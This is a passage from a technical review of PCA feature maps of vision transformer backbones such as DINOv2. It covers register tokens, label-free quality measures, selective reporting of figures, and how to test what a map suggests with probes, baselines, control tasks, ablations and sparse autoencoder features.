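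The absolute losses are small, roughly 0.02 to 0.04 of R², because the full scores were low, at about 0.30 for the neural network and 0.16 to 0.18 for the two tree-based models. The labels came from another model's predictions instead of a ground survey. The last components may not describe density. In a related test, the neural network did worse than a constant guess on squares that contained some slum, so most of its R² came from distinguishing squares with slum from those without.

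The number of components needed also varied by city. Cairo's classifier reached its full performance with 16 components, while those for Cape Town and Colombo needed at least 48. So a cutoff that works on average can remove useful information for a particular city.

In the paper, a dimension labelled "PC36" was the most important one in all four density models and in two of the four classifiers. The label more likely refers to the 36th of the embedding's 64 original channels than to the 36th principal component. The methods section describes the importance analysis as running on the embedding's own dimensions, and the classifiers reached their full scores with only the first 32 components. The result is therefore probably not evidence that a direction with almost no variance can matter more than any other.

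### What the leading components do capture

Published figures for the share of variance in the first three components are hard to find for backbones like DINO. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that the variance of DINO features is highly concentrated in a small subset of channels. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) counts how many components explain 99% of the variance, but that doesn't give the share in the first three. A rough bound comes from the BLIP-2 driving-scene features described earlier, where 17 of 64 components carried 90% of the variance. The first three must hold at least 3/17 of that 90%, or about 16% of the total, but they could hold almost all of the 90%. Because this range is so wide, each map's caption needs to state the share of variance its three components explain.

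Even a small share can be enough for some purposes. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) finds that three components of DINO's patch features are sufficient to represent objects. It fits the components to a batch of images instead of one to keep them stable.

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) took the leading components of a pretrained network's vectors for whole images. They labelled each ImageNet photograph by whether it lay above or below the median on each component, so three components give 2³ = 8 classes. They then trained new networks from scratch on these labels alone. With as few as eight classes, the new networks' features resembled responses in higher visual areas of human and macaque brains at least as closely as the features of a network trained on the usual 1,000 categories. Classes based on the components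 of raw pixels gave much weaker results, so the leading components of a trained network evidently capture meaningful broad distinctions. But reducing the 1,000-category network's own features to their leading components did not reproduce the effect.

### Cleaner maps and task scores

Register tokens offer a good test of whether cleaner maps go with better performance, because Darcet and colleagues trained the same models with and without them. The first three rows below show their results. The last row is from a DINOv3 training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, where registers also removed the high-norm outliers. Each cell gives the score without registers, then with them.

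| Model | LOST, VOC 2007 (%) | ADE20K mIoU (%) | Indoor depth error | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Large | 35.3 → 55.4 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 84.3 → 84.8 |
| DeiT-III, Base | 11.7 → 27.1 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| OpenCLIP, Base | 38.8 → 37.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 78.2 → 78.1 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion | – | 53.2 → 53.0 | – | – |

The maps improved in every case, but performance changed dramatically only in object discovery with LOST, and only for two of the three models tested. Segmentation improved by at most 1.3 points. A change of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to count as a gain or a loss without repeated training runs.

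Differences between the methods explain much of this pattern. LOST relies on raw dot products, so a few extreme vectors can ruin the result for a whole image. A linear probe can learn to ignore the direction in which the outliers are long. Repairing the outliers also can't improve its accuracy much. If 2.4% of patches are outliers, repairing them raises the share of correct patches by at most 2.4 points, even if the probe had every one of them wrong. Many outliers are in plain background, where the probe may already be right.

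OpenCLIP's result is harder to explain. Its LOST score fell on the other two datasets too, from 44.3% to 42.0% on VOC 2012 and from 31.0% to 27.9% on COCO. If LOST used a facet that the outliers don't affect, such as OpenCLIP's value vectors, that would explain why removing the outliers didn't raise the score, but not why the score fell.

The object discovery and segmentation scores also rank the models differently. Without registers, OpenCLIP scored 3.5 points higher than DINOv2 on object discovery but 20 points lower on segmentation. A map that suggests good object discovery is therefore weak evidence that a trained segmentation layer will do well.

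Maps can also stop changing while scores keep improving. Darcet and colleagues found that one register removed the visible spots and brought most of the benefit for dense tasks, but ImageNet accuracy kept improving as they added more, up to 16.

Other repairs also had mixed results. Gram anchoring improved both maps and segmentation scores, but linear segmentation scores hardly changed with the ALiBi encoding of Pawlowsky and colleagues or with the weakening of DINOv3's noise directions.

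A repair can remove the artefacts but damage the content. In a check on DINOv2, *SINDER* (2024) caps the singular values of each linear layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input. Lowering the cap from 2.0 to 1.3 reduced both the number of defective patches and their norms, but when the cap was too low, the meaning of the feature maps seemed corrupted. This judgement came from PCA maps, so it illustrates the risk but does not measure the damage.

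### Putting a number on map quality

To test whether clean maps predict performance more generally, researchers need a numerical measure of quality and results from many models. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, did this for 27 vision encoders. Their simplest measure compares the cosine similarity of nearby and distant patches:

LDS = (average similarity of pairs closer than r) − (average similarity of pairs at least r apart).

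Distance is the number of steps along the rows and columns of the grid, and r is half the grid's height. If nearby patches have an average similarity of 0.6 and distant ones 0.1, LDS is 0.5.

The team wanted to predict how well each encoder would help train an image generator. In a method called REPA, a generator learns faster by matching its internal features to those of a pretrained encoder. The team trained a generator with each encoder and scored its images with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The correlation with FID had a magnitude of 0.85 for LDS, 0.85 to 0.89 for three related measures, and only 0.26 for the encoders' ImageNet accuracy.

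The difference is large enough to be clear even with this small sample. If the 27 encoders were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.70 to 0.93 for LDS and −0.13 to 0.58 for accuracy. Encoders from the same family are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is greater. Higher accuracy also doesn't always bring a better FID in individual cases. The core Perception Encoder reached 82.8% on ImageNet and gave an FID of 32.3, while its much smaller spatial version reached 53.1% and gave a better FID of about 21.

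An intervention makes the argument stronger. Singh and colleagues added a growing multiple of DINOv2's [CLS] token to every patch token. ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. The formula for a shared offset shows why the spatial contrast suffers. If the patch vectors have length one and the added vector has length m and is perpendicular to them, each similarity s becomes

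(s + m²)/(1 + m²).

With m = 1, the similarities rise from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.55, so LDS drops from 0.5 to 0.25. The reverse change, which subtracts part of the average patch vector and rescales each channel, made the generators learn faster with a range of encoders, together with a convolutional layer in place of the MLP that links the two networks.

This is good evidence that spatial structure matters for REPA, but weaker evidence that it matters for segmentation or depth, which the correlation does not cover. LDS is also high for any features that change smoothly across the frame, regardless of what the photograph shows. A backbone with a strong positional gradient could therefore score well, because the gradient makes neighbouring patches alike and distant patches different.

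Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, tracked segmentation performance across 16 self-supervised training methods and found a late decline like DINOv3's in all of them. A mismatch between training and test images doesn't explain the decline. When they trained and tested DINO on the same dataset, the last checkpoint still scored 4.0% below the best one.

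Their measure, DSE, needs no labels:

1. Take the patch vectors from a batch of images and group them with k-means.
2. Compute the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster, and subtract the average radius of the clusters.
3. Add a multiple of the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the features use.

For singular values σᵢ, the effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

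In the tissue example, the singular values are proportional to 10, 5, 3 and 1, and the effective rank is 3.1. It would be 4 if all the channels varied equally and 1 if only one varied.

Dai and colleagues report that DSE closely follows segmentation performance during training. Choosing checkpoints by DSE rather than using the last one improved mIoU by 3.0% on average across four benchmarks. Earlier label-free measures, designed for image-level tasks, correlated negatively with dense performance. The selection procedure returns up to three checkpoints, so the user may still have to choose. The multiple in step 3 depends on how much the measure's two parts vary between checkpoints, so DSE is better suited to comparing checkpoints from one training run than to comparing unrelated backbones.

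Neither study scores the colour map itself, and the map could hide a fault that DSE reveals. The DSE team traced the late decline of MoCo v3, another self-supervised method, to dimensional collapse, in which the features use fewer and fewer directions. If a backbone's features collapsed on to three directions, the map's three colour channels would capture all of their variance. The map might look cleaner even though the features had lost most of their ability to tell things apart. High explained variance therefore doesn't show that a backbone is good.

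### How papers choose what to show

The maps in a paper are usually selected, so they are limited evidence of how a backbone handles a typical image. Suppose one backbone gives a clear map for 90% of photographs and another for 30%. From a pool of 100 photographs, an author can easily find six good examples for either. If the six were drawn at random, the probability that all of them would look good is 53% for the first backbone and less than 0.1% for the second. Six clear maps are therefore strong evidence that a backbone usually gives clear maps if the images were drawn at random, but almost none if the author chose them.

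Many of these figures use photographs with one clear subject. For the DINOv2 maps, Oquab and colleagues remove the background, then fit PCA jointly to three images of the same category. They say the first component "performs very well" as a detector of the main object, and the pictures support this for scenes with one clear subject. The twelve photographs in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* are more varied. Most show one animal, vehicle or building, but the set includes a cathedral interior and a busy street, and the maps keep every patch.

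That paper's colour rule also hides differences between extreme patches and the relative strength of the components. It scales each component to the same variance and passes twice the score through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. An average patch gets 0.5, one that is one standard deviation above average gets 0.88, and one that is three above gets 0.998, so a patch at ten looks the same as a patch at three. The rule suits a comparison of ordinary regions.

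*Jolia* (2026) compares models for three-dimensional CT scans. It drops the first component, which it describes as heavily linked to the background, and colours the next three. In its maps, Jolia's own models separate the heart, bones and liver most clearly, while Merlin, an earlier model, shows little spatial differentiation. Dropping the first component is sensible if it captures the background in every model, but if one model's first component separates organs instead, dropping it removes the best evidence that the model distinguishes them. A grey map of the discarded component for each model would show whether this happened.

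Choosing the best-looking of 48 colourings, as Siméoni and colleagues did for DINOv3, is a milder problem because it leaves the underlying scores alone.

### Where a quick look pays off

Maps remain useful because they take little computation. They need no labels or training, only a run of the backbone on a few images and a short calculation. Dai and colleagues note that evaluating a single checkpoint on a labelled validation set can take more computation than a full epoch of pretraining (one pass through the training images). A team can draw maps for every checkpoint and run the labelled evaluation only on those whose maps look different.

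Maps also show where a fault lies, which an average score cannot do. They revealed the odd background patches in DINOv2 and the false matches in DINOv3.

A map with visible faults is usually more informative than a clean one. A fault that is visible in the first three components accounts for much of the variance, so it will probably disturb methods that rely on distances between patches, such as LOST, TokenCut and k-means, though it may do little harm to a trained probe. A clean map makes such large faults less likely in the images shown, but it doesn't show whether the features contain a weaker signal that the task needs.

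## Testing what a map suggests

Suppose a researcher runs a Base DINOv2 model on photographs of dogs, fits one PCA to all of them and gets maps in which heads are green and bodies are red. The maps appear to separate heads from bodies. Papers often rely on visual inspection alone for such readings. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), for example, describes the cars, hens and flower stalks visible in its PCA maps before it reports any probe. Its later benchmarks test the features in general, but not what the maps suggest about a particular object.

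The claim "the map separates heads from bodies" is too vague to be proved wrong, because it doesn't specify which photographs, how good the separation must be or what to compare it with. A testable version is "In new photographs of dogs, a linear probe on the frozen patch vectors classifies patches as head or body with a balanced accuracy at least 0.10 above that of every baseline." Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on head patches and its accuracy on body patches, so guessing scores 0.5 even if heads are rare. The margin of 0.10 is a judgement, but the researcher should fix it before seeing any results. All numbers for the dog example, here and below, are invented.

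### Is the information present?

The test needs labels for the patches:

1. Collect 200 new photographs and outline the head and body in each, without looking at the feature maps.
2. Label a patch "head" or "body" if at least 80% of its pixels lie in that region. Leave out mixed patches and the background.
3. Use 140 photographs for training and 60 for testing.
4. Train the probe on the training patches and score it once on the test patches.

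New photographs matter because the pattern may be unusually clear in the ones where the researcher first noticed it. Including the background would make the task easier for the wrong reason, since separating a dog's head from grass doesn't require separating it from the dog's body.

All patches of a photograph must go in the same set, either training or test. Neighbouring patches often have almost identical vectors, so splitting patches at random would give most test patches a near-copy in the training set. Several photographs of the same dog should stay together too.

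The photograph is also the right unit for calculating uncertainty. If accuracy varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% interval for the 60 test photographs is 1.96 × 0.2/√60, or about ±0.05. Each photograph has about 100 dog patches, and treating all 6,000 as independent would give an interval of only about ±0.01.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a useful second probe. It labels each patch by a majority vote among the most similar training patches. Because it learns no weights, it tests the same distances that similarity maps and clusters use. In tests by Gutiérrez and colleagues on Pascal VOC, replacing the linear probe with nearest neighbours lowered the Small iBOT model's score by 8.3 points, to 49.7% mIoU, but ReCoCo's by only 4.5 points, to 64.3%. Less of ReCoCo's class information therefore depended on the linear probe's learned weights.

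Both probes use all 768 channels, so neither tests the PCA map. To test the map, the researcher can fit the PCA on the training photographs and give a probe only the three displayed scores. If this probe fails while one using all the channels succeeds, the features contain the distinction, but the colours that suggested it were misleading.

### Colour and position as a baseline

Suppose the linear probe scores 0.82. Some of that could come from simple cues like colour and position, since many dogs have darker muzzles than flanks and heads tend to be near the top of a photograph. The first baseline therefore gives the same type of probe only five numbers per patch: its average red, green and blue values, its row and its column.

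This baseline should include position because the backbone's features often contain it, as the probes by Pawlowsky and colleagues showed. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that position typically appeared around the third to fifth principal component of an image in a Base DINOv2 model, so the third colour channel may partly show position. When they removed the positional directions, the maps stayed smooth, so position isn't the only source of smoothness, but the remaining smooth variation doesn't necessarily follow objects.

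The second baseline is an untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights. The results might look like this:

| Input to the probe | Balanced accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| Features of the trained backbone | 0.82 |
| Colour and position | 0.55 |
| Features of an untrained copy | 0.48 |

The gap of 0.27 between the trained backbone and colour plus position is far larger than the uncertainty, which supports the claim that the features contain information about heads and bodies beyond a patch's average colour and place in the frame. The gap of 0.34 over the untrained copy indicates that training, and not the architecture alone, made this information available to a linear probe. Both baselines' scores are consistent with guessing, and the difference of 0.07 between them is too small to interpret.

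These gaps don't show that the features represent heads specifically. A face has more fine detail than a flank, so a probe that detects fine detail could also reach 0.82. The researcher can add measures of texture to the first baseline. They can also give the same five numbers to a more flexible classifier, since a linear one cannot learn that heads are at either end of the dog. Running the trained probe on heads seen from behind would be a more demanding test. If it fails there, "heads" was too broad a name and "faces" may be better.

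### Why an untrained network already draws edges

An untrained vision transformer can produce a map that looks meaningful because its first step roughly preserves the differences between patches. That step multiplies the 588 pixel values of a patch by a random matrix W to get 768 numbers. If the entries of W are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance 1/768, then for two patches x and y,

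E‖Wx − Wy‖² = ‖x − y‖²,

and the squared distance typically deviates from this average by only √(2/768), or about 5%. Patches that look alike therefore get similar vectors, and patches on opposite sides of an edge get different ones.

The random layers that follow can preserve this pattern because the residual connections carry the vectors forward. With small random weights, attention is almost uniform, so it adds nearly the same average to every patch, and PCA's centring step removes that average. The map is then close to a PCA map of the pixels, in which a dark muzzle stands out from a pale body without any training.

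Convolutional networks can produce useful features even with random weights. *Critical Assessment of Transfer Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) reports that a segmentation model was still workable when its encoder, with 33 convolutional layers, stayed frozen at its random initial weights and only the decoder learned. In a network whose filters looked random, the feature maps still showed meaningful structure. One explanation it cites is that random convolutional filters respond to images much like wave-shaped filters, which pick out edges and stripes.

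*Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports 99.4% accuracy on handwritten digits for a network with random weights. It cites earlier random networks that reached 53.2% and 74.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, although their creators may have trained more than the final layer. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) studies closure, the tendency to treat separate fragments as one complete shape. The effect was clearly above zero before training and stronger afterward.

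Convolution favours local patterns by design, so these effects may be stronger or weaker in a transformer. The researcher should therefore measure them in the architecture being studied, using several random initialisations, and show the resulting maps beside the trained model's. The untrained features also need their own scaling and probe settings, because settings chosen for the trained model could make the baseline look worse than it is.

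### Control tasks

A flexible probe can do much of the work itself, as the trained decoder did in the segmentation experiment. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same in all sentences. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They define

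selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could learn almost any labelling of the words. Its high score is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a common way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

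Patches don't come from a fixed vocabulary, so the dog test needs a substitute for words. The researcher could sort the dog patches into 2,000 groups by their pixels, then randomly label each group "head" or "body", using the same label for every patch in the group across the training and test photographs. Labelling each patch separately wouldn't work, because even a probe that memorised every training label couldn't predict the labels of new patches.

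Suppose the linear probe scores 0.82 on the real task and 0.60 on this control task, a selectivity of 0.22, while a larger network scores 0.84 and 0.80, a selectivity of 0.04. The network's extra 0.02 on the real task is then no reason to prefer it. The result also depends on the number of groups, because a linear probe on 768 channels can fit any labels for up to 769 points in general position. It could therefore memorise a few hundred compact groups perfectly.

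Control tasks are still a standard recommendation, for instance in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but they have been criticised. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that selectivity ranked its own probing method last, contradicting its other tests. It questions whether control accuracy depends only on the probe, since some representations may make the random labels easier to learn.

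Hewitt and Liang's own results support that objection. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise. Selectivity is therefore more useful for choosing between probes on one set of features than for ranking backbones.

### From presence to use

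Even a selective probe with strong baselines shows only that the information is available. The probe has its own weights, and the rest of the network may not use the direction it found. For example, a breed classifier might compute w·f from a feature vector f. If the head–body direction u is perpendicular to w, moving f along u doesn't change the classifier's output, even though a probe could still separate heads from bodies perfectly.

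To test use, the researcher has to choose an output, change the features and measure the effect. Suppose the output is the breed predicted by a classifier on the [CLS] token. With u as a unit vector along the probe's weights and μ as the average dog patch over a reference set, the edit to each dog patch is

f′ = f − ((f − μ)·u)u.

This ablation of the direction u sets every patch's score along u, f·u, to the average and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if head patches score 3, body patches score −1 and the average is 0, all of them score 0 afterwards. When the average is far from zero, using it is safer than setting f·u to zero, because the network may never have processed vectors with f·u near zero.

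The effect of editing patch tokens depends on the layer. If they are edited at layer 8 of 12, the later layers can pass the change on to the [CLS] token. An edit after the last layer cannot affect a classifier that reads only [CLS]. DINOv2's standard classification head also reads the average of all patch tokens, as *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) explains, so an edit after the last layer can change its output directly. However, if μ were the average of all patches in the same image and the edit covered all of them, their average would stay the same and so would the output.

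The edit also needs a control of similar size. A random direction among 768 accounts for about 0.13% of the variance on average, but a direction that dominates a PCA map might account for 10%. Removing the dominant direction could do more damage simply because it changes the features more. A fairer comparison removes another principal component with similar variance, or about 77 random directions together.

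Suppose breed accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.74 after the head–body edit, but only to 0.88 after the control edits. This is evidence that the classifier depends on information along u at that layer. The same direction may also carry fine detail or sharpness, so the result doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the distinction between head and body.

If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, and the researcher should train a new probe on the edited features. If the new probe still scores 0.80, most of the information remains in other directions, which the later layers may be using. For a stronger test, the researcher can remove the new probe's direction too and repeat until the score approaches 0.5, though each step also removes more of the other information in the features.

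To test whether the breed prediction depends on the head's pixels, you can cover the head and compare the effect with that of covering an equally large part of the body. This doesn't show whether the model could still predict the breed if its features didn't distinguish heads from bodies. Covering patches also makes the images unnatural, a problem that affects all deletion tests.

### Finding candidate directions with sparse autoencoders

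A probe finds a direction only for a distinction that someone has labelled, and PCA favours directions with high variance. Sparse autoencoders offer a third source of candidates. They rewrite each patch vector x as a sum of a few learned directions dₖ from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σₖ zₖdₖ, with zₖ = max(0, wₖ·(x − b) + βₖ).

The coefficient zₖ, called the code, measures how strongly feature k is active on the patch. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping most codes at zero, either by penalising their sum or by allowing only a fixed number to be active.

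The directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than channels. Suppose heads shift the vectors along (1, 0) and brown fur shifts them along (0.6, 0.8). Principal components are perpendicular, so they can match at most one of these directions, whereas an autoencoder can learn both. Like PCA, though, an autoencoder minimises squared error, so it can miss a distinction that accounts for very little of the variance.

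Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on a Base DINOv2 model, using 1.4 million ImageNet images and allowing eight active features per token. The dictionary reproduced over 88% of the variance. They then trained linear probes for three tasks and ranked the features by multiplying each one's average activation by its effect on the probe's output.

The tasks relied on different features. The 50 most important features for segmentation all followed object outlines. Those for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture. For classification, the top features of several classes included some the team calls "Elsewhere" features. In photographs of rabbits, a feature of this kind is active on patches outside the rabbit, but becomes inactive if the rabbit is removed.

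A heat map of an "Elsewhere" feature makes the classifier appear to rely on the background, although the feature depends on the object. The same mistake is possible with the dogs, because a feature that is active only on their bodies may respond to a head being visible elsewhere in the image. Covering the head would reveal this, because the feature would then disappear from the body patches.

The ranking measures which features the added linear probes use, not which ones DINOv2's own layers use, so it doesn't replace an ablation inside the network.

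In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people examined and described about 6,600 features across all layers of a label-supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. One feature in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of various animals, so a feature like it would be a good candidate for the dog example. To find one, the researcher would compare each feature's codes on head and body patches in the training photographs, then confirm the best candidates on the test photographs. The confirmation is essential because, among 32,000 features, a criterion that 1% pass by chance would accept 320 useless ones.

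The same work tested whether selected features account for the models' class scores on 1,500 ImageNet images. It compared them with random features in two ways. One kept only the chosen features, and the other replaced them with their median values across the dataset. The percentages are averages over different numbers of features:

| Test | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score retained with only the selected features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
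| Score retained with only random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Score lost without the selected features | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Score lost without random features | 78.1 | 90.1 | 84.4 |

Removing the selected features eliminated nearly the whole score, but removing random ones eliminated most of it too, so the loss alone is weak evidence that the selection was right. The comparison between the first two rows is much stronger evidence.

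### Does an ablation survive a new random seed?

An autoencoder trained again from another random start learns a partly different dictionary, so a "head feature" could be an accident of one training run. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by comparing what the features do. Li trained five autoencoders for each of several settings and paired the features of any two so that their directions agreed as closely as possible. For each sampled pair, Li ablated one feature, separately ablated its match and compared the resulting changes δ and δ′ in all of the encoder's output tokens:

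ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖².

The ablation counts as carried over if ε is at most 0.25. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much has an ε of 0.25, so it just passes.

| Encoder and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that pass (%) | Features that pass with all four other seeds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12 | 8 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41 | 33 |
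| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70 | 58 |

No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so a lenient threshold does not explain the passes. But the 70% figure is the best case. In the setting Li used to develop the test (DINOv2's layer 11 with 6,144 features), 41% passed, so the later layer and smaller dictionary behind the 70% figure both seem to help.

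At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions still failed the test, because two features can point the same way but be active on different patches. A check that needs less compute compares what the two features add to the tokens at the edited layer. It predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so a researcher can use it for screening and reserve the full test for important features.

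Fel and colleagues tried to avoid the instability by restricting each direction to an average of real feature vectors. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), which Li cites, attributes the apparent stability of such autoencoders to how they are initialised and how stability is measured.

A feature that passes Li's test has a repeatable effect, but its name may still be wrong. Li tried to name features after the object categories annotated in COCO, a large photograph collection. For the median feature, the best-matching category accounted for only 8% to 10% of the feature's total activity on patches. Labels for parts, like the head and body outlines in the dog example, might fit better.

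Fel and colleagues also question whether a concept is a direction. They propose that patch vectors are sums of mixtures of typical examples, which would make "rabbit" a bounded region among animals. Moving a vector far along one direction could then take it outside the range the network normally produces. They consider their evidence compatible with this idea, not proof of it. This possibility is another reason to keep edits within the range of real features and compare them with edits of similar size.

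### What a report of a feature map must state

Some papers already give most of the details that another person needs. Tandon and colleagues, for instance, specify that their transformer features come after the final normalisation, without the extra tokens, from 128-pixel images on a 16 × 16 grid. *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Visual Models* (2024) lists its PCA steps one by one, including the use of 500 test images at 560 pixels, which gives 40 × 40 patches. A complete report states:

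- The exact backbone checkpoint, including its size, whether it has registers, and any edits to its weights or activations.
- Where the images come from, how many the author examined and how the author chose the ones shown.
- The resizing and cropping, input size, patch size and resulting grid.
- The layer, the facet, the tokens left out and the normalisation.
- For PCA, which patches of which images went into the fit, whether the data were centred, and the share of variance in each displayed component. If the author removed the background, the report also needs the threshold and the rule for choosing the sign. Oquab and colleagues, for example, state that they drop patches with a negative first score.
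- The colour limits, any clipping, the assignment of components to colours, how many versions the author tried, and the method of enlarging the map.
- For a similarity map, how the author chose the seed and whether the features were centred. For clusters, their number and how stable they were across starts and crops. For a saliency map, the method and the output it explains.
- The same map for a noise image and for an untrained copy of the network, drawn with the same settings.
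- The claim in a form that can fail, with the labels, the split by image, the type of probe, every baseline and an interval that treats images as the unit.
- For any claim about use, the layer and tokens edited, the values that replaced the originals, the output measured and the effect of control edits of similar size. If the direction came from a sparse autoencoder, the report also gives the dictionary size and the result for at least one other seed.
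- The code and, if possible, the raw feature vectors, so that others can redraw the map with different choices.
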